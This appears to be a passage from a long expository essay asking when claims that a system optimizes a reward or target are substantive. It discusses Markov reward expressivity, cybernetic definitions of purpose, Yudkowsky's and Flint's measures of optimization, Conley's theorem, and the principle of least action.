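The counterexamples leave open which preferences a Markov reward can express. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) answers this with a theorem about preferences over histories and lotteries between them. If the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, they can be represented by a utility function u on histories. We can then always construct a reward by giving the agent, at each step, a reward equal to the resulting increase in u. Bowling and colleagues point out that the reward hypothesis then holds trivially, but the reward may depend on the entire past.

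To get a Markov reward, they add an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. Let t be one step of experience, and let A and B be two ways in which things might continue. In the simplest case, without discounting, consider two gambles on a fair coin:

- Heads gives t followed by A, and tails gives B alone.
- Heads gives t followed by B, and tails gives A alone.

The axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between these gambles. Both offer the same chances of t, A and B, and differ only in whether t comes before A or B. With discounting, the outcome that includes t has probability 1/(1 + γ) instead of a half, and the other has probability γ/(1 + γ). The discount factor γ may depend on t but must lie between 0 and 1.

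In terms of utility, the axiom is u(t, A) − u(t, B) = γ(t)·[u(A) − u(B)]. An earlier step can therefore weaken or remove a preference between two continuations, but can't reverse it. If we let B be the empty history, set its utility to 0, and write r(t) for the utility of t alone, the equation becomes u(t, A) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(A), which is a discounted sum of Markov rewards. The converse also holds, so a Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms.

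The robot's owner violates the fifth axiom by preferring an evening of watering after a morning of sweeping, and an evening of sweeping after a morning of watering. The four classical axioms allow this. The example with the unreachable state fails for a different reason, which is that Bowling and colleagues assume we judge policies only by the histories they produce.

Caution about risk can also violate the fifth axiom, because it can make the best choice depend on earlier rewards. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive either 0 or 1 more. If it dislikes variation in its total strongly enough, it will choose 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so that the total is always 1.

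Other goals violate the classical axioms themselves. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) discusses an animal that gathers as much food as it can while keeping risk within a limit. Suppose the limit is a 5% chance of death. A nearby field offers 4 units of food at a 4% risk, and a distant one offers 10 units at 8%. The nearby field is better, because the distant one exceeds the limit. Now suppose the animal stays safely at home half the time. The nearby field then gives an average of 2 units at a 2% risk, and the distant one gives 5 units at 4%. The distant field is now better, because it gives more food and is within the limit. Mixing each field with the same third option, staying home, has reversed the preference, which the independence axiom forbids.

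This is a good example of a goal that no expected reward can represent, if the animal has a fixed limit rather than a strong dislike of risk. Hamidi and Deacon's argument against completeness is less convincing. They observe that evolution produces organisms that occupy separate niches and can't be ranked against each other, but this doesn't show that any one organism has incomplete preferences.

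### Adding memory

The owner can solve the robot's problem by recording in the evening state which job the robot did in the morning. A reward of 1 in the evening for doing the other job then gives each acceptable policy 1 a day and the other two policies nothing. Bowling and colleagues note that *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) resolves the original counterexample by constructing states in this way.

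The method is useful in practice. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, describe a robot that should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and hasn't yet received it. If the state records only current requests and deliveries, this reward isn't Markov. One remedy is a reward machine, which has finitely many internal states that change as events occur and determine the agent's reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that the machine supplies enough memory to make such a reward Markov, so standard learning algorithms work.

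Memory also removes the restriction on the traveller. If the state includes the previous town, a reward on states alone can give 1 for being in each town after arriving from the right one, which makes the loop strictly best. We could keep adding detail to the state, much as finer distinctions between outcomes accommodated Maurice's preferences. Once the state contained the whole history, every policy would depend only on the state, and the trivial construction would apply to all of them, including the lamp robot's coin-tossed table.

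The claim that a policy optimizes some reward is still substantial if the reward's memory has a fixed limit. Ten bits of memory and two colours of light give 2,048 combinations, while a complete policy for 20 rounds of the lamp game has about 733 billion entries. A reward that depends only on those combinations can make only a tiny fraction of such policies strictly best, even if we see the policy before choosing the machine that updates the memory.

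One could also fix the state by a rule that includes only what helps predict what happens next. This is close to Kosoy's proposal for instrumental reward functions. The time of day is enough to predict the next time of day, so the rule excludes a record of the robot's morning job. But the result depends on how much of the world we model. In a real house, watering the plants wets the soil, which affects what happens to them. A model that includes the soil can express much of what the owner wants without any added memory.

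Whether such additions to the state are legitimate depends on whether the task or the behaviour came first. Abel, Dabney and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, suggest using their algorithms to detect when a state description is too poor for a task. That makes sense for Alice, who has a task and needs a reward that conveys it. An observer who starts with behaviour and adds to the state description until some reward fits is choosing a target after the fact.

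### Other ways to specify a goal

Engineers have many alternatives to Markov rewards. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 of them and settled all 289 ordered pairs, by proving in each case whether one can express every ordering of policies that the other can. They considered only policies that depend on the current state, including ones that randomize. Some of the differences are easy to illustrate:

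| Way to specify a goal | How it scores a policy | Something it can't express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Expected discounted sum | Both jobs every day, in either order |
| Average reward | Long-run average per step | A preference about the first day only |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a statement about the whole history is true | A strict ranking of three policies when nothing is random |
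| Reward machine | Discounted sum with finite memory | Reaching the exit eventually, however long it takes |
| Any function of histories | Expected value of the function | At least an even chance of success, with no credit for more |
| Direct ordering of policies | None needed | Nothing |

The exit example works because the probability of eventually leaving jumps from zero to one once a policy has any fixed chance of leaving at each step, however small. A reward machine's score changes only slightly when the policy changes slightly, so it can't treat every positive chance as equally good and zero as worse. A statement in the logic is either true or false of a history, so without randomness it can give three policies at most two different scores.

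Expressive power helps someone convey a goal but is a drawback in explaining behaviour. A direct ordering of policies can express any task, so the claim that some ordering ranks a given policy first rules out nothing. The same trade-off appears in Miura (2023), *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, which gives an agent several rewards and accepts a policy if the total for each reward reaches a set minimum. Two rewards solve the robot's problem. The first gives 1 for each watering and the second gives −1, with minimum totals of 2 and −8. If γ is 0.9, the two acceptable policies total about 5.26 and 4.74 on the first reward and −5.26 and −4.74 on the second, so both meet both minimums. Always sweeping fails the first minimum with a total of 0, and always watering totals 10 on the first reward but fails the second minimum with −10.

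Miura proves that this method can pick out any set of fixed-action policies, as long as no acceptable policy behaves exactly like an unacceptable one. The proof allows one reward to exclude each unacceptable policy. In an environment with 81 policies, of which 2 are acceptable, that could mean 79 rewards. A claim that allows so many rewards is close to a list of what the agent doesn't do. A claim limited to two rewards chosen beforehand would be much stronger.

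In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that a single Markov reward can't express most goals that combine several objectives or involve attitudes to risk. It also can't express most "modal" goals, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does, such as always being able to return to its starting point.

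*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) brings this work together by comparing goals with sentences. A reward is like a string of words, and its meaning is the preference between policies that it expresses. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank policies in the same order. For example, a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours might add a reward for beating yesterday's time. Without a penalty for getting slower, the best plan is to alternate between slowing down and speeding up. With a suitable penalty, the added rewards leave the best plan unchanged.

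Some details of the comparison between goal languages are not yet settled. Abel and Ho list average reward as more expressive than Markov reward, but Subramani and colleagues proved that each can express something the other can't. Abel and Ho also restate the 2021 result as if every finite environment had a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward expresses. This is too strong, because in an environment with a single state, Alice can convey any set of acceptable policies by giving a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest.

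Abel and Ho leave open which further axioms goals should satisfy, and whether a theory of goals should start from rewards or from preferences. Rewards are easier to compute with. But someone who starts from preferences and learns them from a source other than the behaviour in question can discover that no reward of the chosen kind fits them.

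## Balls, rocks and bottle caps: targets read off physical motion

The robot's owner can say which policies she prefers, but anyone who says that a ball optimizes when it rolls into a hollow has to infer the target from the ball's motion. People have tried to define purpose or optimization by motion alone since at least the 1940s, but it is hard to keep such a definition from covering everything that moves and then stops.

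### Purpose as a final condition

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. As Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to a short paper central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. The paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), calls behaviour purposeful if we may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event.

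They did not want this to cover every machine. A clock runs in an orderly way but not towards any particular final condition, and a gun can fire at random. A torpedo that steers towards its target does have a purpose. They also required purposeful behaviour to be active, meaning that the object itself supplies the energy, which seems to exclude a stone rolling downhill.

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that the definition covers any object that reaches any end state. The paper that proposed it never defines "correlation", and in the ordinary sense any two things are correlated because they stand in some mutual relation. Suppose a clock's spring runs down and the hands stop at twenty past four. The clock supplied its own energy and its hands reached a definite position relative to the wall, so the definition lets us call that position its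 goal. Ralph Barton Perry (1917), in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, had made a similar point about a body that slows down and stops. We notice the state of rest because it is so unlike motion, but we have no more reason to think that the body moved for the sake of resting than for the sake of any other later moment.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950). Their best example, which *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, is a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if machinery steered it instead of a human driver. Taylor accepted that the reply removed some difficulties, but still doubted that anyone could identify an inanimate object's goal without bringing in human purposes.

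The car is a persuasive example because we can imagine the man dodging. If the car turns whenever he does, we have evidence about its target before it reaches him, without knowing where it finally stops. Rosenblueth and colleagues had already described this in 1943 as negative feedback, in which an object's distance from its goal controls what it does next. The clock has no such feedback, so if someone moves its hands forward an hour, they will stop at twenty past five. Feedback therefore answers Taylor better than the "final condition" does, but Rosenblueth and colleagues did not require it throughout a movement. A snake strikes at a frog too fast to correct its aim, and they still counted the strike as purposeful. To tell that snake from one that lunges at random, we would have to watch it strike at frogs in different places.

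### Yudkowsky's measure

We could instead accept any final condition as a target and measure how hard it would be to reach by chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the measure used to score the stone on the hillside in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It takes the share of outcomes that rank at least as high as the actual one and converts that share to bits. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), reaching the second-best of eight outcomes scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits.

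With 1,024 equally likely outcomes, as on the hillside, a ranking made afterwards gives a score of 10 bits every time. If the ranking is made first, chance alone gives 10 bits only about once in 1,024 tries. It gives 3 bits or more one time in eight, and the average is about 1.4 bits. A score of 10 bits is therefore good evidence of optimization if the ranking came first, but no evidence if it came afterwards.

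Yudkowsky raised this problem himself, asking how we know that no mind wanted the random-looking sequence a coin produces over 30 flips. He answers that a description of what the mind wants should shorten our description of what happens. Reporting the flips takes 30 bits. Naming the sequence as a target also takes 30 bits, so positing a mind saves nothing. If the next 30 flips produce the same sequence, naming the target still takes 30 bits, but reporting all 60 flips one by one would take 60.

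Even then, a simpler description may work just as well. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to adds nothing. Yudkowsky thinks talk of optimization is useful when we can't predict a system's intermediate steps in detail but can still predict a narrow final outcome.

The score also depends on what we think would have happened without optimization. In the discussion below *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one participant imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but the first scores far more bits. The same person noted that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and argued that working out the right default probabilities is basically the whole problem. Another participant described a ball that gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one and ten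 times as often as in a small one. It would be circular to turn these frequencies into a utility function for the ball and then use that function to measure how well the ball does.

### Flint's definition

Yudkowsky's measure depends only on where a system ends up. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Alex Flint proposed a definition that also depends on where the system would have ended up from other starting points and after outside interference. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move into a small target set of states from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. Mathematicians call such a target set an attractor. Flint applies the definition to a whole physical system, such as a building site with its builders, without trying to separate the part that optimizes from the part it acts on.

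One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by making (x² − 2)² as small as possible. It starts with a guess and repeatedly moves x a little way down the slope. If each move is 0.05 times the slope, a first guess of 1 leads to 1.2, then 1.334, then 1.393, and so on towards 1.414. If someone overwrites the guess with 1 halfway through, the program works its way back. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after a change like that.

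Flint's claim that the first guess can be any number is wrong. A guess of −1 leads to −1.414, and a guess of 10 leads to −186 and then to ever larger numbers. The mistake shows that a claim about a basin can be false, unlike a claim about the indicator function, which fits whatever happens.

The definition also limits what someone can achieve by choosing the target afterwards. Suppose a system has 1,024 possible starting states, and we run it once from each. If every run ends in the same state, the target set has one member and the system has narrowed the possibilities by log₂(1,024/1) = 10 bits. If every run ends in a different state, the target set needs 1,024 members to cover them all, and the narrowing is 0 bits. We read the target off the motion in both cases, but the number of distinct end states determines the result. Those states needn't form a natural group. If all the runs end in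 four states with nothing obvious in common, the system has still narrowed the possibilities by 8 bits, so we can avoid the dispute over grue and other contrived categories.

### Five test cases

A ball in a bowl passes Flint's test because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside the rim, and rolls back if someone pushes it. Flint calls this a weak case, because a small barrier on the slope would stop the ball. A robot trying to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier, so the ball and robot together would withstand more kinds of disturbance.

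A commenter suggested to Flint the example of a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. The rock does not count as optimizing, because if we move it out of the box, it stays out. The only target set it reaches from every starting point contains every place the rock could be, so the narrowing is 0 bits, as it was for the stone on the level floor.

Another commenter raised a harder case, noting that nearly every leaf ends up as dirt, however it starts out, and asking whether leaves optimize for being dirt. Flint replied that decay increases entropy, which roughly measures how many microscopic arrangements of matter look the same to us. Far more arrangements of a leaf's atoms look like dirt than like a leaf, so the target set is nearly as large as the whole space of arrangements, and the leaf has not narrowed the possibilities.

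Flint gave the same reply about a hot stone that cools to the temperature of the air. As a toy model, suppose the stone has 50 atoms, the air has 50 molecules, and they share 50 units of energy, with at most one unit per atom or molecule. The stone starts with all 50 units and ends with between 20 and 30 as the energy spreads out. About 97% of all arrangements fall in that range, so cooling narrows the possibilities by only 0.04 bits. But if we record only how many units the stone has, 11 of the 51 possible values, from 0 to 50, are in the range, and the narrowing is log₂(51/11), or about 2.2 bits.

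Flint's reply therefore depends on counting microscopic arrangements, which causes trouble for other examples. Flint regards a growing tree as a clear case of an optimizing system. One reader asked about a mushroom growing in a sealed chamber of dirt and air. Its growth also increases entropy, so the chamber's atoms have more possible arrangements afterward. If this disqualifies the leaf, it should also disqualify the mushroom, and probably the tree. It seems better to accept that the leaf counts as an optimizing system if we track only whether it is a leaf or dirt, and that this result isn't very interesting.

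The last case is a bottle cap, which Daniel Filan used as an objection to earlier definitions. Suppose a bottle contains ten molecules of water vapour, each of which would be equally likely to end up inside or outside if the bottle were open. With the cap on, all ten stay inside. With an open bottle, the probability of this is 1 in 1,024, so the cap scores 10 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. The problem comes from comparing the capped bottle with an open one, not from ranking outcomes afterwards, since people put caps on bottles to keep the water in.

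Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap. The molecules start inside and stay inside, so the target set is as large as the basin, and the cap would not bring back a molecule placed outside. A reader objected that Flint had got this result by choosing the basin, and proposed a basin that includes molecules anywhere in the room. An ordinary cap still fails with that basin, but a cap that let molecules in and never out would pass. A cap that did this without using energy would break the second law of thermodynamics, but a pump could do it. The reader advised starting with a basin larger than the target and then checking how the system behaves. That is a good rule because it prevents anyone from choosing the basin to get the answer they want.

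### Can a target set fit everything too?

Some readers wanted Flint to replace the target set with a utility function, and to say that a system optimizes if it tends to increase that function despite disturbances. One reason was that some goals have no final state. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible will always try to go faster, so no set of speeds is the target. Flint answered that every system would then count as optimizing, because we can always find an ordering that its behaviour follows. The rock in the empty box was a reply to this. It doesn't move whether we disturb it or not, so the only orderings that fit rank all its positions equally, and we can exclude those just as we exclude a target set that contains everything.

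Another reader thought that target sets had the same weakness as orderings, since we can always say that the states a system ended up in were its targets. Flint replied that most systems have no tendency towards any small set. If we nudge a satellite, it stays in its new orbit, and if we change a variable in an ordinary program, the program doesn't correct itself. The reader then suggested expanding the target set to include every direction in which a disturbed system might fly off. But that set would no longer be small, so the reader concluded that target sets have to be small, much as utility functions have to be simple.

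Flint rejected the comparison with simplicity because the simplest utility function is a constant, which fits a system that wanders anywhere. Flint cared instead about whether the function has peaks that the system reaches from a wide range of starting points. This seems right, and it means Flint was too pessimistic about orderings. If one ordering of states has to cover every starting point and every disturbance, many systems will fit only a constant ordering.

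Someone can still inflate the measured optimization by choosing what counts as a state. One reader described adding dummy variables that the system always resets to zero, which makes the basin as large as we like without changing the size of the target. Similarly, a program that sets an 8-bit variable to zero narrows 256 values to one, which counts as 8 bits of optimization. The same program with a 64-bit variable gets 64 bits, though it does no more work.

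The choice of target can also change whether a system counts as optimizing. Flint first said that billiard balls on a table are not an optimizing system, because moving one ball while the others are rolling changes where they all come to rest. A commenter proposed a broader target, "all the balls are still", which the table reaches from almost any start, and Flint agreed that the table qualifies in that sense. Both judgments are correct because they concern different targets, so a claim that the table optimizes has to specify the target.

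The definition also excludes some things that people might want to include. A machine might guard a chess position for as long as it can, but make no attempt to restore the pieces once someone moves them. Its target set is the same as its basin, so it fails for the same reason as the bottle cap. A program that solves an optimization problem in one step, by algebra, doesn't approach the solution gradually, so there is no process to disturb along the way. One commenter preferred to drop outcomes and define optimization by the computation inside a system, such as planning towards a goal.

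### Whether simple attractors count

Philosophers had discussed the ball in the bowl long before Flint. Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, held that goal-directed behaviour is plastic, meaning it can reach the goal from different starting points, and persistent, meaning it adjusts when something gets in the way. Bedau argues in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that this account faces an "equilibrium problem". A marble in a bowl and a pendulum that friction brings to rest both meet these conditions, but hardly anyone thinks they have goals. Nagel admitted that if nearly every process counted as goal-directed, the term would be superfluous.

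Nagel tried to exclude such systems by requiring several independent variables. His standard example of a real goal was the way that the kidneys and muscles keep blood at about 90% water. Bedau works through several versions of the requirement and finds a counterexample to each:

- If two independent variables have to govern the system, a pendulum on a rubber band passes, because temperature changes the band's length.
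- If there have to be two independent restoring forces, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet below it passes.
- If the restoring forces also have to be coordinated, the kidneys and muscles fail, because each responds separately to the water in the blood.

Bedau concludes that the approach fails because it tries to do without any notion of value. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, finds that critics of the 1943 paper made a related objection, that a goal has to belong to an agent.

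Dovetail takes the opposite view about optimization in *Defining optimization*, which accepts that simple attractors are optimizers and suggests that the more interesting ones are those we call agents. This is compatible with Bedau's argument, because someone can say that a marble optimizes without saying that it has a goal. The word "optimizer" also keeps its meaning, because the claim that something has an attractor can be false. It is true of the marble but false of the satellite and the rock in the empty box.

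Even Bedau's list of systems that pass is slightly too long, because it includes a frictionless pendulum, whose "equilibrium" is to swing back and forth forever. If we push such a pendulum, it will swing higher forever after. It has no tendency to return to its old swing, so it isn't persistent.

### Conley's theorem

The frictionless pendulum matters because a theorem by the mathematician Charles Conley might seem to prove that everything optimizes. The theorem is about flows, which are rules that carry every state of a system smoothly forward in time. Conley proved that every flow on a compact space of states, roughly one that is bounded and includes its own edges, has a continuous function of the state that decreases along all motion that is not recurrent and stays constant along recurrent motion. A state is recurrent in this sense if we can return to it by following the flow for long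 stretches with a nudge between them, however small we require the nudges to be.

Negating this function gives a utility function that rises whenever the system isn't repeating itself. For a ball rolling in a bowl with friction, the negative of the ball's energy is one such function. This is much more impressive than the indicator function, because it depends only on the present state and the same function works from every starting point. It is the best mathematical support for the dynamics version of the objection, which holds that any physical dynamics tends towards some target.

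But the theorem doesn't cover recurrent motion, and all motion in a closed system without friction is recurrent. The pendulum is the simplest case. Its state is its position and velocity, and it returns to exactly the same state after each full swing. If a function of the state fell during the swing and never rose, it would have two different values for the same state, which is the same contradiction as with the traveller who paid to go round three cities. A function that never rises must therefore stay constant.

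More complicated closed systems may never repeat exactly, but two classical results lead to the same conclusion. Liouville's theorem shows that as a frictionless system moves, any region of its possible states keeps the same volume, although its shape may change. Henri Poincaré proved that if the whole space of states has a finite volume, almost every state eventually comes back as close as we like to where it started. A continuous function that had fallen on the way would have to climb again to get back near its old value, so no continuous function can fall along the motion without ever rising. Conley's theorem is still true of these systems. But if their space of states is all in one piece, the function it supplies has the same value everywhere, so it is just the constant utility function again. (Physicists also describe frictionless motion by a principle of least action, but the action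 is a property of a whole path and not of a state.)

Liouville's theorem also rules out Flint's kind of target. If we divide the space into 1,024 cells of equal volume, states that fill every cell at the start can't fit into fewer cells later, so the narrowing is always 0 bits. Whole classes of physical systems, not only the stone on the level floor, are therefore counterexamples to the dynamics version of the objection.

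The ball in the bowl loses energy to friction, but friction only transfers that energy to the atoms of the bowl and the air. If we include all those atoms, the system is closed and frictionless. One of Flint's readers concluded that no closed physical system fits the definition. The ball fits it only because we track the ball and ignore the atoms. As the ball's possible positions shrink to a single point, the atoms' possible arrangements multiply to compensate.

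Yudkowsky describes the same trade with a switch that decides whether the world is saved. Forcing an unknown switch into the right position removes one bit of uncertainty, and the laws of physics require us to move that bit somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. We don't mind, because we care about the switch and not the photon. *Defining optimization* adds that many physical systems eventually spread out over all their possible states, so any optimization in them is temporary. If we sealed up the ball and the bowl and waited an extremely long time, the atoms would at some point happen to throw the ball back up to the rim.

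An observer therefore has to choose which variables to track, and can misuse that choice. For the cooling stone, one choice gave 0.04 bits and another gave 2.2. Choosing variables before watching the system is less dangerous than choosing a target freely, because most choices of variables won't reveal any narrowing. Someone who tracks the position of a satellite, or of the rock in the empty box, will find no narrowing.

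### Adding a clock

Every system shows narrowing if we include the time since the start in the description of its state. A pendulum then never returns to the same state, because each swing ends later than the last. The negative of the elapsed time is a continuous function that falls along all motion, so by that standard every system optimizes for a later time, and we don't need Conley's theorem to show it.

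Flint's definition becomes trivial in the same way. If we watch the rock in the empty box for 1,024 hours and define a state as its position together with the hour, the rock will reach the last hour from any state. States in the last hour make up 1/1,024 of the total, so the rock gets 10 bits. Pushing the rock can't delay its arrival, so it also passes the test of recovering from disturbances better than any ball or tree.

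The remedy is to leave elapsed time out of the state, along with anything that merely records it, such as a counter or a complete memory of past states. Including such a record would turn states back into histories. Ngo's traveller could similarly claim to have returned to San Francisco in a different state, slightly older and with memories of San Jose.

Things that change with age are harder to classify. The commenter who asked about the leaf also mentioned knives that get blunter with use, and complained that Flint's definition seems to cover anything that differs in some way between youth and old age. A knife's bluntness does work a little like a clock, but it isn't guaranteed to increase with time, since an unused knife may stay sharp for years and someone can sharpen a blunt one. "Knives in this kitchen tend to get blunt" could therefore turn out to be false, unlike "knives in this kitchen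 tend to get older".

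## Light rays and the principle of least action

A frictionless pendulum has no target state, but physicists can find something special about its motion by comparing whole paths instead of states. They have done this since the seventeenth century, first for light and later for most of mechanics. Their principles sound like optimization claims, such as that light takes the quickest path or that a planet moves with the least action. But a whole path is a history, and any history comes first under some ranking. So we need to ask whether these principles rule anything out, or whether physicists could have written one for any motion.

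### Fermat's principle

In 1662 the mathematician Pierre de Fermat derived the bending of light from the principle that light takes the quickest path between two points. Glick (2023), in *The principle of least action and teleological explanation in physics*, illustrates this with Richard Feynman's example of a lifeguard who has to reach a swimmer. Running is faster than swimming, so the quickest route covers more beach and less water than a straight line would.

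Suppose light crosses from air, where its speed is v₁, into water, where its speed is v₂. Let α and β be the ray's angles from the perpendicular to the surface in air and in water. If we move the crossing point a tiny distance d towards the destination, the path in air gets longer by d·sin α and the path in water gets shorter by d·sin β. The travel time changes by d·(sin α/v₁ − sin β/v₂). On the quickest path this change must be zero, because otherwise a small move one way or the other would save time. So sin α/sin β = v₁/v₂, which is Snell's law of refraction. Light is about three-quarters as fast in water as in air, so a ray that meets the surface at 45° continues at about 32°.

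Pierre Maupertuis, who announced a principle of least action in 1744, thought Fermat had picked the wrong quantity. Veldman (2023), in *Mathematizing Metaphysics*, explains that Maupertuis accepted Newton's view that light speeds up in denser materials, which would make the quickest path bend the wrong way. Maupertuis therefore supposed that light minimizes mass times speed times distance, which he called action. The same calculation then gives sin α/sin β = v₂/v₁. If light is four-thirds as fast in water as in air, the ray again continues at 32°.

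Two different targets therefore fit the same angles, so measuring angles could not decide between them. But Fermat's principle requires light to travel more slowly in water than in air, while Maupertuis's requires it to travel faster. In 1850 Léon Foucault found that light is slower in water. Neither Fermat nor Maupertuis could have adjusted his principle to fit this result, so it is evidence for Fermat's version.

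Even so, light does not always take the quickest path. Suppose a lamp and an eye are inside a circular mirror with a radius of 1 metre, each 75 centimetres from the centre and on opposite sides of it. Light that reflects from the point on the mirror midway between them travels 2.5 metres. If it reflected from a point 30° further round, it would travel about 2.42 metres, so the real path takes longer than nearby paths. Jean d'Alembert and Patrick d'Arcy cited concave mirrors in arguing against Maupertuis in the 1750s.

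### Hamilton's principle

The modern principle, due to William Rowan Hamilton, uses a different quantity that is also called action. A system's Lagrangian, L, is its kinetic energy, which comes from its motion, minus its potential energy, which comes from its position. The action is the integral of the Lagrangian over time, S = ∫ L dt. Hamilton's principle states that the real path makes the action stationary, meaning that slightly different paths that start and end at the same places and times have the same action to first order.

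Suppose a particle of mass m, with no forces on it, goes from position 0 to position 1 in one unit of time. If it moves steadily, so that x = t, its speed is 1 and the action is m/2. If it starts slowly and speeds up, so that x = t², its speed is 2t and the action is ½m ∫ 4t² dt = 2m/3. The particle takes the first path, as Newton's laws also require. We can blend the two paths by setting x = t + ε(t² − t), where ε is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The action is then m/2 + mε²/6. This has no term linear in ε, so an ε of 0.01 raises the action by only about 0.003%.

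Here the stationary action is also the least, but Gray and Taylor (2007), in *When action is not least*, show that this often fails for longer motions. One of their examples is the harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on an ideal spring. Suppose the weight takes 2 seconds to go back and forth once, and we compare paths that start and end at its resting position. If it never moves, which the laws of motion allow, the action is 0. Now imagine that it moves out and back in T seconds, following x = A sin(πt/T). The action of this path is a positive multiple of 1/T² − 1. If T is less than 1 second, which is half a period, the action is positive, so staying still has less action. If T is 1.5 seconds, the action is negative, so the imagined path has less action than staying still, which is what the weight actually does.

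A path that goes out to one side and then to the other in the same 1.5 seconds has an action proportional to 4/T² − 1, which is positive. Staying still is therefore a saddle point of the action, neither a minimum nor a maximum. *Condition for minimal Harmonic Oscillator Action* (2021) gives an elementary proof that the oscillator's real path is guaranteed to have the least action if and only if the elapsed time is less than half a period.

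The action is never a true maximum, because small, rapid wiggles add a lot of kinetic energy to a path and hardly change its potential energy. Gray and Taylor note that even Joseph-Louis Lagrange got this wrong, and that people make the same mistake about Fermat's principle. The ray in the circular mirror takes the longest route only among routes made of two straight lines, since a wiggly route would be longer still. *Metaphysics of the Principle of Least Action* (2015) stresses that the principle appeals to possible paths as well as the actual one, and the mirror example shows why we have to specify which possible paths to compare.

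The claim that nature always takes the path of least action is therefore false, which means it wasn't empty. But as Gray and Taylor explain, a path obeys the laws of motion if and only if every sufficiently short stretch of it has the least action.

### A principle for every law

Every law of motion has a minimum principle if any kind of principle is allowed. To construct one, we move all the terms of the law to one side and write it as E = 0. For a weight on a spring with friction, E = ẍ + γẋ + ω²x, where ẋ is the velocity, ẍ is the acceleration, γ is the strength of the friction and ω is the rate at which the weight would oscillate without friction. The integral of E² along a path is never negative, because a square is never negative, and it equals 0 when the path obeys the law at every moment. Every motion that obeys the law therefore minimizes this integral.

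The same trick would work for a law that made planets move in squares. It would even work for a single recorded motion if we let E be the difference between x and the recorded position at each moment. This is the physics version of the indicator utility function, except that the best score is 0 instead of 1. We can't calculate the score without already having the law.

Acharya (2021), in *Variational principles for nonlinear PDE systems via duality*, distinguishes this least-squares method from a search for a principle whose stationary paths obey the original law. For example, solutions of the decay law ẋ + x = 0 shrink in proportion to e⁻ᵗ. The integral of (ẋ + x)² between fixed endpoints is stationary whenever ẍ = x, which is also true of a quantity that grows in proportion to eᵗ. To exclude the growing quantity, we have to require the integral to be zero and not just stationary, which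 is the same as requiring the quantity to obey the law.

### Which laws have a Lagrangian

The question is harder if we want a principle like Hamilton's. The Lagrangian may then depend only on time, positions and velocities, and its stationary paths must be exactly the motions that obey the law. Mathematicians call the search for such a Lagrangian the inverse problem of the calculus of variations.

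Hermann von Helmholtz published a test in 1887. It resembles a simpler test for a map of slopes. Suppose someone reports how steeply a hillside rises to the east and to the north at every point. The reports can describe a real hillside only if the eastward slope changes as we walk north at the same rate as the northward slope changes as we walk east. Helmholtz's conditions do a similar job for paths. Write the law as equations Fᵢ = 0, one for each coordinate qᵢ. Then, leaving aside complications about the overall shape of the space, some Lagrangian gives exactly these equations if and only if the following hold for every i and j:

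- ∂Fᵢ/∂q̈ⱼ = ∂Fⱼ/∂q̈ᵢ
- ∂Fᵢ/∂q̇ⱼ + ∂Fⱼ/∂q̇ᵢ = d/dt (∂Fᵢ/∂q̈ⱼ + ∂Fⱼ/∂q̈ᵢ)
- ∂Fᵢ/∂qⱼ − ∂Fⱼ/∂qᵢ = ½ d/dt (∂Fᵢ/∂q̇ⱼ − ∂Fⱼ/∂q̇ᵢ)

With a single coordinate x, these reduce to the requirement that ∂F/∂ẋ equals the rate of change of ∂F/∂ẍ. For the spring with friction, ∂F/∂ẋ is γ and ∂F/∂ẍ is 1, whose rate of change is 0, so the equation passes only if there is no friction. But we can multiply the equation by exp(γt) without changing its solutions. Then ∂F/∂ẍ is exp(γt) and ∂F/∂ẋ is its rate of change, γ·exp(γt), so the equation passes.

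The resulting Lagrangian is the ordinary one for a spring, multiplied by exp(γt). *Dissipative Hamilton Jacobi Dynamics and the Emergence of Quantum Wave Mechanics* (2026) describes the drawback of this method: the Lagrangian depends explicitly on time, and the corresponding energy-like quantity is not conserved.

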